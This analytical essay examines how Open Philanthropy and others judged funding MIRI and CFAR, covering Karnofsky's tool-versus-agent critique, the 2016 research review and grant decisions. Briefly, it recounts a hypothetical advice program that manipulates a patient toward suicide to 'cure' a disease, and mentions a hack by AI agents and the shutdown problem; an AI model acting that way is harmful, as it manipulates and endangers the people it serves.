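The staff also told him about Tallinn, who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas without finding one. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place.

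In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his full case in a long LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. As he understood the institute's argument, someone may soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more capable than people in every relevant way. The AGI would try to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and nobody would be able to stop it. Researchers must therefore work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one that fits what humans want. Karnofsky had three main objections to this argument.

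First, Karnofsky thought that even an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute had a proof that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove that a system is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. The institute's plan would risk the world on a complicated theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

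Second, Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one to the user, who can ignore it. An agent would also work out the best action, but would then carry it out. Most software could run as a tool, he argued, so people should expect the same of AGI. A tool wouldn't want anything and would have no reason to deceive its users, who could examine its reasoning and ask it to help design a safe agent. In his view, the institute might be making catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build Friendly agents.

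He expected some readers to answer that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. But he wrote that anyone reckless enough to do that would hardly slow down to apply the institute's theory. He thought it would make more sense to work on security measures that stopped people from launching unsafe agents.

Third, the institute's theory would matter only if the future went a rather specific way. Specialised AI might transform the world before AGI arrived, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent already involved making it helpful. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

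He also doubted that the organisation could do what it had set out to do:

- It had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his main objections.
- It lacked impressive endorsements. Two well-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hadn't publicly endorsed its specific views.
- It had few ways of finding out whether it was succeeding, and its targets were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers.
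- Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but had few achievements to show for it.
- Much of their time went on blog posts, popular books and rationality training.
- A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget.

Karnofsky also praised the staff's sincerity and said the new leaders were an improvement. But he rejected the idea that the goal was important enough to justify a gift "even at a tiny probability of success", and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

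He thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving more at its funding level at the time, because losing donations would push it to improve, though he didn't want it to lose all its money. He suggested that donors who wanted to reduce existential risk could put their gifts in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better recipient. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of the institute's official replies, and said he would probably try to raise money for it himself if it answered his objections well.

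### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of the post and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. He was harsher in a comment below the post, where he wrote that the institute had for years lacked a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, all of which he had found described in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He added that a lack of money hadn't been the barrier to many of these.

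Muehlhauser later answered the post point by point. The institute had won court judgments against the two former employees responsible for the theft, and at least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly. It lacked endorsements partly because it hadn't tried hard to get them. It had spent its time building a community because serious research on Friendly AI would need several million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, which it lacked. He denied that the case for its work depended on one unlikely scenario. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted, and that researchers could start improving the odds of a good outcome now.

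He also argued that donors should pay for the institute's reforms, since improving it would be easier than starting a new organisation. This partly conflicts with his admission that a lack of money hadn't been what prevented many basic improvements. But his stronger reason for more funding was that the institute couldn't yet afford a research team, and withholding money would have delayed hiring one.

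In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI would also need experts in Friendly AI, because someone would still have to specify mathematically what counted as good advice. One reader had imagined a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a message that death is certain and near, predicting that the patient will respond with suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost. Even when the advice is good, users may have to trust it without being able to check it, as with a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a cure for cancer.

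Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that software usually gives advice and waits. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and a trading program that waited for a human to approve each order would be useless. People notice only the small part of software that interacts with them. To explain why the institute hadn't discussed tools, he listed famous AI researchers and science-fiction writers who had thought about the dangers of AI and proposed quite different solutions.

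He showed that "just give advice" is harder to define than it sounds, but not that a program which waits for a person to act is as dangerous as one which doesn't. Waiting still gives people a chance to notice a mistake. Muehlhauser had a better argument against relying on tools. Because agents are more powerful, the seventh team to develop AGI might build one even if the first six built only tools.

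### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) why he had come to take AI risk much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant to MIRI that year.

Karnofsky thought his largest mistake was assuming in 2012 that people with the right expertise must have strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to publish them. His best guess was that these arguments had something to do with tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the institute's questions or feared looking unserious, and they didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk.

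The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published the book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer, and had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher using his distinction between tools and agents. After reports from a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments didn't exist. No established field covered the subject, and nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff.

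He also became less confident about tools as he learned more about how engineers were building AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results, which might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. The newer methods also made it very hard for people to follow a system's reasoning. Finally, he thought MIRI had become better run and more focused.

Karnofsky's old assumption had some basis, since an idea that experts ignore is often a bad one. But their silence is much weaker evidence when nobody has a professional reason to examine the idea. Karnofsky decided to investigate odd but potentially important ideas sooner, though he still wouldn't fund them without investigating them thoroughly.

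### The 2012 objections in the age of AI agents

Karnofsky's expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool has not held up well. Early chatbots came fairly close to his description, since they answered questions and left people to act. Companies have since connected the same kind of model to web browsers and other software. They now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because customers want finished work and checking each step takes time. The hack by OpenAI's agents that Redwood Research helped to investigate shows that such systems can do far more than display a route on a map. Karnofsky's hope that users could read a program's reasoning has not held up well either.

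But today's agents don't look much like the institute's picture either. Developers train them instead of writing a utility function and proving it safe. AI has also improved in many steps, which has given researchers working systems to study. Karnofsky was therefore largely right that a theory of Friendliness worked out in advance would miss the systems people built. He was wrong to expect the underlying question to stop mattering, since it is today's alignment problem and funders now spend heavily on it.

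Two of his reasons for not funding MIRI in 2012 have become arguments for the work it does today. In his first objection, which has held up best, he doubted that even the most careful team could safely launch an all-powerful AI relying on its own theory. MIRI's call for an international halt now rests on a similar doubt. He also suggested that stopping people from launching unsafe agents would be more useful than developing theories of Friendliness, and MIRI's governance team now works on how to prevent such launches.

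## Judging research that few people can assess: the reviews of MIRI

By 2016 Karnofsky took the danger from AI seriously, but he still had to decide whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce it. Funders can usually base such a judgement partly on outside evidence, such as a product's sales, a medicine's trial results or academics' criticism of one another's papers. Little such evidence existed for MIRI, because nobody was buying theories of idealised reasoning and MIRI worked outside mainstream academia on questions that often fitted no established subfield. Its theories would face their real test only when somebody used them to build a very capable AI, and by then it might be too late to correct a mistake.

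Open Philanthropy found MIRI so hard to evaluate that it organised an unusually thorough review in 2016 and explained the resulting grant at length.

### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a bigger grant would pay for more new staff. This also made the set less likely to include papers written with Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of the advisers reviewing it.

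All five results came from the Agent Foundations programme. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something you could in principle work out. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, gives the example of a late digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the digit, but someone who hasn't calculated it should think a 5 and a 3 equally likely. MIRI wanted general rules for such cases, because even a very capable machine will have to make predictions about calculations it can't finish.

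One paper, *Inductive Coherence*, offered a method that respected logical relations between claims. If two claims couldn't both be true, for instance, their probabilities never added up to more than 1. Another, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, offered a method that learned from patterns, such as how often each digit of pi had come up so far. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted. MIRI had just found a way to combine them, called logical induction, but hadn't yet written it up. Another paper, *Optimal Predictors*, was an unfinished draft.

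The remaining paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about how software that proves theorems could reason reliably about programs like itself. Gödel's theorems show that this is impossible in full generality.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the written papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all worked on AI at universities or companies. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews as outsiders. No outsider saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey, who handled grants on AI risk, and Christiano reviewed a presentation of it.

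Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it would make AI safer. Nick Beckstead, who had debated with Karnofsky about the institute in 2010, now worked for Open Philanthropy and led the investigation. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a whole day to discuss what they had found.

### What the reviewers found

Most reviewers thought the papers were technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy said its advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. This was a harsh verdict on an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the five results weren't MIRI's whole output and its newer staff had done much of the work.

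The paper on theorem-proving software was an exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it, but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a realistic problem. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* called MIRI's researchers smart but thought they lacked "real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer cautioned that he or she hadn't read their papers carefully.

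The advisers also doubted that the research would be much use even if it succeeded. They generally didn't think that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method now used to build all the leading AI systems. Open Philanthropy called its own judgement about the agenda's usefulness "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of it could be valuable if pursued effectively.

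One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Q-learning is a popular method that trains a system by trial and error, but the system tends to overestimate how good its options are. Double Q-learning is a variant that corrects this and improves the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but replied that ordinary machine learning researchers were likely to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would neglect.

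### MIRI's forecasts

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper good, bad or "meh":

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Reviewer impressed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Reviewers unimpressed |
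| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Reviewers unimpressed |

Soares correctly expected a cool reception, but he gave the paper that did best only a ten per cent chance of success. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in its proofs and said they left the result unproven but could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

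The choice of papers may have made MIRI look worse than it was. Soares had thought of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as halves of one result, and didn't find either very compelling alone. He gave another paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review, but it wasn't among the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

MIRI also argued that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. Yudkowsky added that the most useful ideas in AI safety would look simple, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with a problem for years would read the solution and think that anyone could have found it. For example, he thought it was already progress to stop joking about who would dare to hold an AI's off switch and recognise that nobody knew how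 to make an AI indifferent to being switched off.

If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a donor thinks the research has a 50 per cent chance of being valuable, and that reviewers are unimpressed by 95 per cent of worthless research. If they are also unimpressed by 80 per cent of valuable research, a bad review barely changes the donor's view:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.46$$

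If good reviewers would dislike only 40 per cent of valuable research, the chance falls to about 30 per cent.

MIRI's argument is plausible, but a group doing worthless research could make it too. It is also a much stronger reply to the outside reviewers than to Dewey, who had many conversations with MIRI's staff during his 100 hours. Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after that effort, which should carry more weight with a donor than the opinion of a professor who had read one paper.

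Soares and the advisers agreed that, by default, people would probably build very capable AI without deeply understanding how it reasoned. He was more pessimistic than they were about making such a system safe, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Soares thought these two differences, rather than the mathematics, were the main disagreement. Someone could be excellent at judging a proof about probabilities without knowing who was right on either point.

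### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because of its doubts about the research. It could also have given nothing, and it thought people could argue for any amount in between.

Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI $500,000 for one year, partly because it didn't fully trust its own review. MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about related questions for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the work better, but as a former collaborator he may also have started out closer to MIRI's way of thinking.

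Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant besides MIRI's theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since 2001 and had helped other researchers and organisations, including CFAR, to get started. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI might be similarly useful again in ways nobody could predict. It wanted more researchers in the field, including some who were unusually worried about what could go wrong, and it thought MIRI's new machine learning programme might turn out better than the old one. It also thought MIRI should get some payment for the great deal of time its senior staff had given the review.

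Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also worried that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy settled on half a million dollars a year, the amount it thought would best signal its attitude. This was about what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, so other donors might read the size of the grant as a rating of MIRI's research, although much of the money was for other contributions.

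MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers because the papers they disliked had led directly to logical induction.

### How much one good review should count

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its support from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as by far the largest contribution the institute had received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to provide more than half of a recipient's budget, so that other funders would share the cost and the recipient would stay independent.

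The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but said they cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. It hadn't previously found anyone similarly qualified who was nearly as excited about MIRI's research.

How much one review should change a funder's mind depends on how many people the funder has asked. Suppose some research has a ten per cent chance of being valuable. Each qualified reviewer, judging independently, has a 30 per cent chance of being enthusiastic if the research is valuable and a five per cent chance if it isn't.

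| What the funder learns | Chance that the research is valuable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The only reviewer it asked was enthusiastic | 40% |
| At least one of ten reviewers was enthusiastic | 21% |
| Exactly one of ten reviewers was enthusiastic | 4% |

With ten reviewers, the chance that exactly one is enthusiastic is about 12 per cent if the research is valuable and about 32 per cent if it isn't. A single enthusiast in a large group is therefore evidence against the research, even though the same opinion from a sole reviewer would have been strong evidence for it.

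Open Philanthropy had a stronger case than the last row suggests. The outside reviewers in 2016 hadn't seen logical induction, which MIRI thought was much stronger than the papers they read, and none of them had the new reviewer's combination of qualifications. Still, Open Philanthropy had sought out such a person, and someone who already cares about AI safety may be more easily excited by the work. The review was a good reason to take logical induction more seriously, but a second opinion from an equally qualified person would have been valuable before a grant of this size.

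On the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It said that it wouldn't normally give so much on the strength of one review, and that MIRI's record and unusual outlook also counted. Another reason, unrelated to the research, was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like an exceptional endorsement of MIRI.

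### The committee that averaged its votes

By 2019, Open Philanthropy was finding it hard to decide how much to give the larger effective altruist organisations it supported. It set up a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers instead of relying on one member of staff. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the organisations and discussed it. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the recipients, and could vote to save some for later. The average of the votes determined the grants.

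Suppose three members have $9 million to divide between MIRI and a training programme:

| Member | MIRI | Training programme | Save for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $9m | $0 | $0 |
| Dev | $0 | $6m | $3m |
| Ema | $0 | $6m | $3m |
| Average | $3m | $4m | $2m |

MIRI gets $3 million, although most members would have given it nothing. Averaging has the same effect as letting each member allocate a third of the budget. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, much as SFF did with the S-process.

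Members using this method, unlike participants in the S-process, don't state how the value of a grant changes as it grows. Carla may think MIRI should get exactly $3 million. If she votes for $3 million and the others vote for $0, MIRI gets only $1 million, so she would have to vote for $9 million to get the result she wants. Members' votes may therefore depend as much on how they expect the others to vote as on what the organisation needs.

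The committee set Open Philanthropy's last two grants in this series:

| Year | Grant | Period | Average per year | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50m | Staff judgement after the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25m | Staff judgement after one strong review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33m | Committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85m | Committee's votes |

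The 2019 grant came on top of the 2017 one, and together they gave MIRI about $2.6 million a year. The four grants total about $14.6 million, more than half of which came in 2020. Open Philanthropy published far less about the later grants. It explained the 2019 and 2020 grants in a few sentences each, referring to its earlier assessments and saying that the committee's judgements set the amount. It didn't publish the individual votes or another review of MIRI's research.

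Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wasn't providing as much oversight and vetting as it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. In 2020, when Open Philanthropy had just given MIRI $7.7 million, the last detailed public review of MIRI's research was more than three years old and mostly unfavourable. Someone who gave to MIRI because of that grant might have assumed that experts had checked the research recently. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two of its own teams.

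Records of the 2020 grant also give different amounts. When MIRI announced the grant, about $6.24 million was to come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped its planned partnership with him. It says that it received none of his money and that Moskovitz and Tuna paid his share. MIRI therefore got the full amount, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), a record kept by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists only $6,243,750, almost a fifth less.

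The grant and the money still due from 2019 came to $4.38 million a year. MIRI expected this to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for 2020 and 2021, although Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's budget.

### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy also wanted the committee to preserve its "hits-based philosophy". Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes may make up for the failures. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $30 million given to a reliable charity. The funder has done three times as much good as if it had given all $10 million to that charity, although anyone who looked at one grant at random would probably have found a failure.

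Hits-based funding suits research that few people can assess, because a funder who waits for most experts to agree will usually fund an idea only after it has stopped being neglected. It also explains why Open Philanthropy cared so much about one enthusiastic reviewer when the average opinion of MIRI's work was low. A hits-based funder mainly wants to know how likely a very large success is, and a well-qualified enthusiast can raise the funder's estimate even if most reviewers remain unimpressed.

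But a funder still needs a probability it can defend. If a breakthrough in Agent Foundations would have been worth $1 billion of other safety research, spending $14.6 million was worthwhile if the chance of producing one was above about 1.5 per cent. If it would have been worth $100 million, the chance had to be almost 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy's phrase "a nontrivial chance" could cover either figure. Without such an estimate, hits-based giving comes close to the weak version of the argument from high stakes, in which the size of the possible benefit justifies any grant.

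Hits-based giving can also be used to excuse any failure afterwards, so the fair way to judge a grant is by what the funder knew at the time. The 2016 grant is easy to defend on that basis. It was small, and Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI closely and published both its doubts and what it would need to see before renewing its support in the longer run. The 2017 grant is harder to defend, but it followed a real result and a strongly positive review of it.

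The case for the 2020 grant looks weakest. MIRI had begun new research projects in 2017 and kept most of the work secret, fearing that it might help people build dangerous AI sooner. In December 2019, two months before the grant, MIRI reported "steady progress" but said that its concrete results so far were disappointing. Venture capitalists usually start small and invest more as a company proves itself, but Open Philanthropy raised its annual support from about $2.6 million to $4.38 million when outsiders could see less of MIRI's main research than before. Committee members may have had private information that justified the increase, and they may have valued MIRI's other work, but other donors had no way to check.

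### What MIRI concluded

Ten months after the 2020 grant, Soares announced that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him explaining that MIRI had tried to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that trains deep-learning systems. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive.

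Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or looked for something new. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field.

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave a more favourable account of some of this history, stressing that it was a personal opinion. The employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how agents work. The employee said that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but had still been the right bet, and that MIRI's other great success was the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

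Another participant asked how MIRI could tell whether its successes were valuable. The employee's answer about Agent Foundations shows that other researchers found the ideas interesting, but not that they made any AI system safer. The employee also said that donors who want to buy a known product should give less of their money to MIRI, which plans to continue the approach that hits-based funders support, trying varied projects that mostly won't work out.

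Open Philanthropy's grants may also have helped pay for MIRI's book and policy team, which none of the reviewers considered. The grants were general support, so MIRI could spend them as it chose. According to MIRI, large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans meant it didn't need to raise money for several years. It still had about $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, when it was preparing the book and building the policy team. If that work turns out to matter, some of the return on grants made for mathematics will have come from publicity. By the time Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, it was doing very different work from what his foundation's advisers had reviewed ten years earlier.

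### Whether the reviewers were right

Soares's admission of failure doesn't prove the reviewers right, because he was writing about the mostly secret research that MIRI started after they had reviewed papers from its Agent Foundations programme. MIRI continued some work related to Agent Foundations and was still publishing on it in 2020.

The reviewers' forecast about deep learning is better evidence in their favour. They said MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by about 2036. Ten years later, deep learning produces the most capable systems, and their developers haven't built them on a theory of logical uncertainty. Soares had been more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but MIRI's attempt to find different foundations didn't change this.

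Soares was more pessimistic than the advisers about making AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and MIRI may still be right about that. Developers can't yet reliably tell what aims a deep-learning system will pursue, which is what MIRI was worried about. But MIRI's failure to build an alternative doesn't show that deep-learning systems are impossible to align. MIRI also didn't conclude that the reviewers' favourite kinds of research were better. It said in 2020 that it had lost hope in its own approach but was no less pessimistic about most other approaches.

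A donor in 2016 could therefore have accepted both the reviewers' doubts and MIRI's warning. The natural choice would have been to fund safety research on the deep-learning systems that companies were already building. Few people were doing such work, and the donor would have seen sooner whether it was working, because researchers could test their ideas on real systems.

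## Judging an organisation by the people it trains: CFAR

Until 2020, donors usually gave to CFAR because they thought too few people were working on AI safety and wanted to recruit more. They hoped that talented participants at its workshops would meet people who were worried about AI and change careers as a result.

### How a workshop could make AI safer

The value of a workshop to an AI safety donor is the sum, over everyone who attends, of:

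$$\text{change in the chance of a new career} \times (\text{value of the new career} - \text{value of the old one})$$

Suppose a summer course makes each of 30 people ten percentage points more likely to join MIRI. It produces three extra recruits on average. A donor who thinks each recruit does \$400,000 more good at MIRI than elsewhere would value the course at \$1.2 million. If the donor then loses faith in MIRI's research and cuts that figure to \$100,000, the course's value falls to \$300,000, although the teaching hasn't changed. If the recruits would otherwise have joined a better AI safety group, the course does harm.

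Open Philanthropy made this kind of correction in 2016. When it decided to fund CFAR, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished reviewing MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of such recruiting, though it was still quite unsure.

A recruit can also change the value of the organisation that hires them. Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI after a summer programme that CFAR ran in 2015. He was mainly responsible for logical induction, a result that later persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its support for MIRI.

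### Open Philanthropy's three grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant for CFAR's general work was $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management and operations fell below its normal standards and had improved little in the previous two years, so about 70 per cent of the money, $720,000, was for improving them through higher salaries, new administrative staff and outsourced accounting. Another $120,000 paid for a European summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, and only $100,000 went on workshop scholarships.

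Open Philanthropy thought other donors were unlikely to pay for CFAR's repairs on this scale. CFAR's last winter fundraiser had gone badly and left it with very small reserves.

Some signs suggested that the workshops changed people's careers. Open Philanthropy believed they had played a significant role in founding the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, and that the 2015 summer programme had found researchers for MIRI. But it worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

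CFAR's milestones included better accounts, regular updates for supporters and published figures on how alumni had changed their plans. Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, such as whether scholarship holders would have attended without the money and whether AI risk groups had hired anyone because of CFAR. The questions about careers mattered more to an AI safety donor than whether the accounts had improved, but they were much harder to answer.

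In January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR another $1 million over two years, saying that CFAR had largely met its milestones. This time it planned to judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided adequate evidence of improved careers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy made a final "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year's operations, to give CFAR time to find other funders. It didn't say why it was leaving or whether the evidence had been adequate, so other donors couldn't learn much from its decision. It did keep funding CFAR's American summer camp for high-school students, with $700,000 in 2022.

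The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, had already become less confident in CFAR. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, Oliver Habryka recommended giving CFAR $150,000. He thought its introductory workshops had recruited people, made some of them better at their jobs and, most importantly, spread good habits of argument through the community. But many early staff had left, and those who remained seemed less interested in the introductory workshops. CFAR had also skipped its autumn fundraiser while it investigated its mistakes involving a community dispute panel. Habryka mainly wanted the grant to keep CFAR from having to lay off staff before he had time to judge its future.

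### Surveys before and after a workshop

CFAR tried harder than many small nonprofits to measure its effects. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) compared 135 participants' answers shortly before a workshop with those they gave about a year later. Their satisfaction with work rose by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the original group. They also reported planning their projects better. Their incomes and working hours didn't change. The share who solved a logic puzzle rose from 34 to 43 per cent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

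The study had no comparison group, so the participants might have improved anyway. To check for steady improvement, Keys compared people who answered the second survey after six months with those who answered after eighteen. Those who waited longer hadn't gained more, which suggests that the workshop, or something else around that time, made the difference. But people may sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover. Keys had little evidence on this beyond a poll of CFAR's staff, who thought participants tended to arrive when their lives were going slightly better than usual.

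A workshop can also teach people which answers sound good, and Keys admitted this might explain some of the gains, including the one in planning for obstacles. CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012, but a larger one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

An AI safety donor wouldn't have learned much even from a perfect trial of these outcomes, because someone can become happier and better organised without doing anything about AI.

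### Counting changed careers

CFAR (2017) therefore looked at what its alumni were doing. Staff read survey answers and counted people whose current path seemed valuable, seemed substantially better than their old one and owed a significant part of the change to CFAR. They found 159 among 894 alumni, or about 18 per cent:

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating | 32 |
| Preparing for technical AI safety work, with no job in it yet | 28 |
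| Other careers inspired by effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruist or AI organisations besides MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or related summer camps | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The total of 159 mixes very different things. Someone could qualify by giving an extra $5,000, and the 28 people preparing for AI safety work might never find any. CFAR also counted jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI. A donor who shares MIRI's view that these companies are building something catastrophic might consider some of those jobs harmful. But CFAR may also have missed some successes, because about half of the alumni hadn't filled in the survey.

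CFAR then interviewed some of its most successful alumni and wrote profiles of 22. It judged that 13 had gained at least as much expected impact as a new employee adds to an effective altruist organisation. But all 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came, and eight had already made it a major focus. Staff had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived, so these were the participants most likely to have done valuable work without CFAR.

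The same difficulty affects CFAR's finding that its special AI programmes increased each participant's impact about 3.3 times as much as ordinary workshops did. Suppose 40 of every 100 people on an AI programme later work on AI safety, compared with 12 of every 100 at an ordinary workshop. If 35 of the 40 and 10 of the 12 would have done so anyway, the AI programme changed five careers and the workshop two, but a count of alumni working on AI safety would still give 40 and 12.

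A lottery among similarly qualified applicants could show whether CFAR's AI programmes led more people to go into AI safety. The programmes were well suited to a lottery because they chose from people who already wanted to do the work. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share who go into AI safety, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. The 2019 summer programme with MIRI had 31 participants, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*, so reaching 80 participants would have taken about three summers with every place allocated by lottery.

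### What alumni think would have happened without CFAR

There is no comparison group, so the best evidence may be what alumni think they would have done without CFAR. CFAR (2017) collected such guesses in a set of case studies. Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 to 60 per cent. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning research, put the chance that she would never have joined without CFAR at between 10 and 50 per cent. Together, these estimates imply that CFAR added between 0.4 and 0.8 researchers in expectation, compared with two in a simple count. Taylor also thought she would have joined later without CFAR, and Garrabrant guessed that he would most likely have arrived half a year later.

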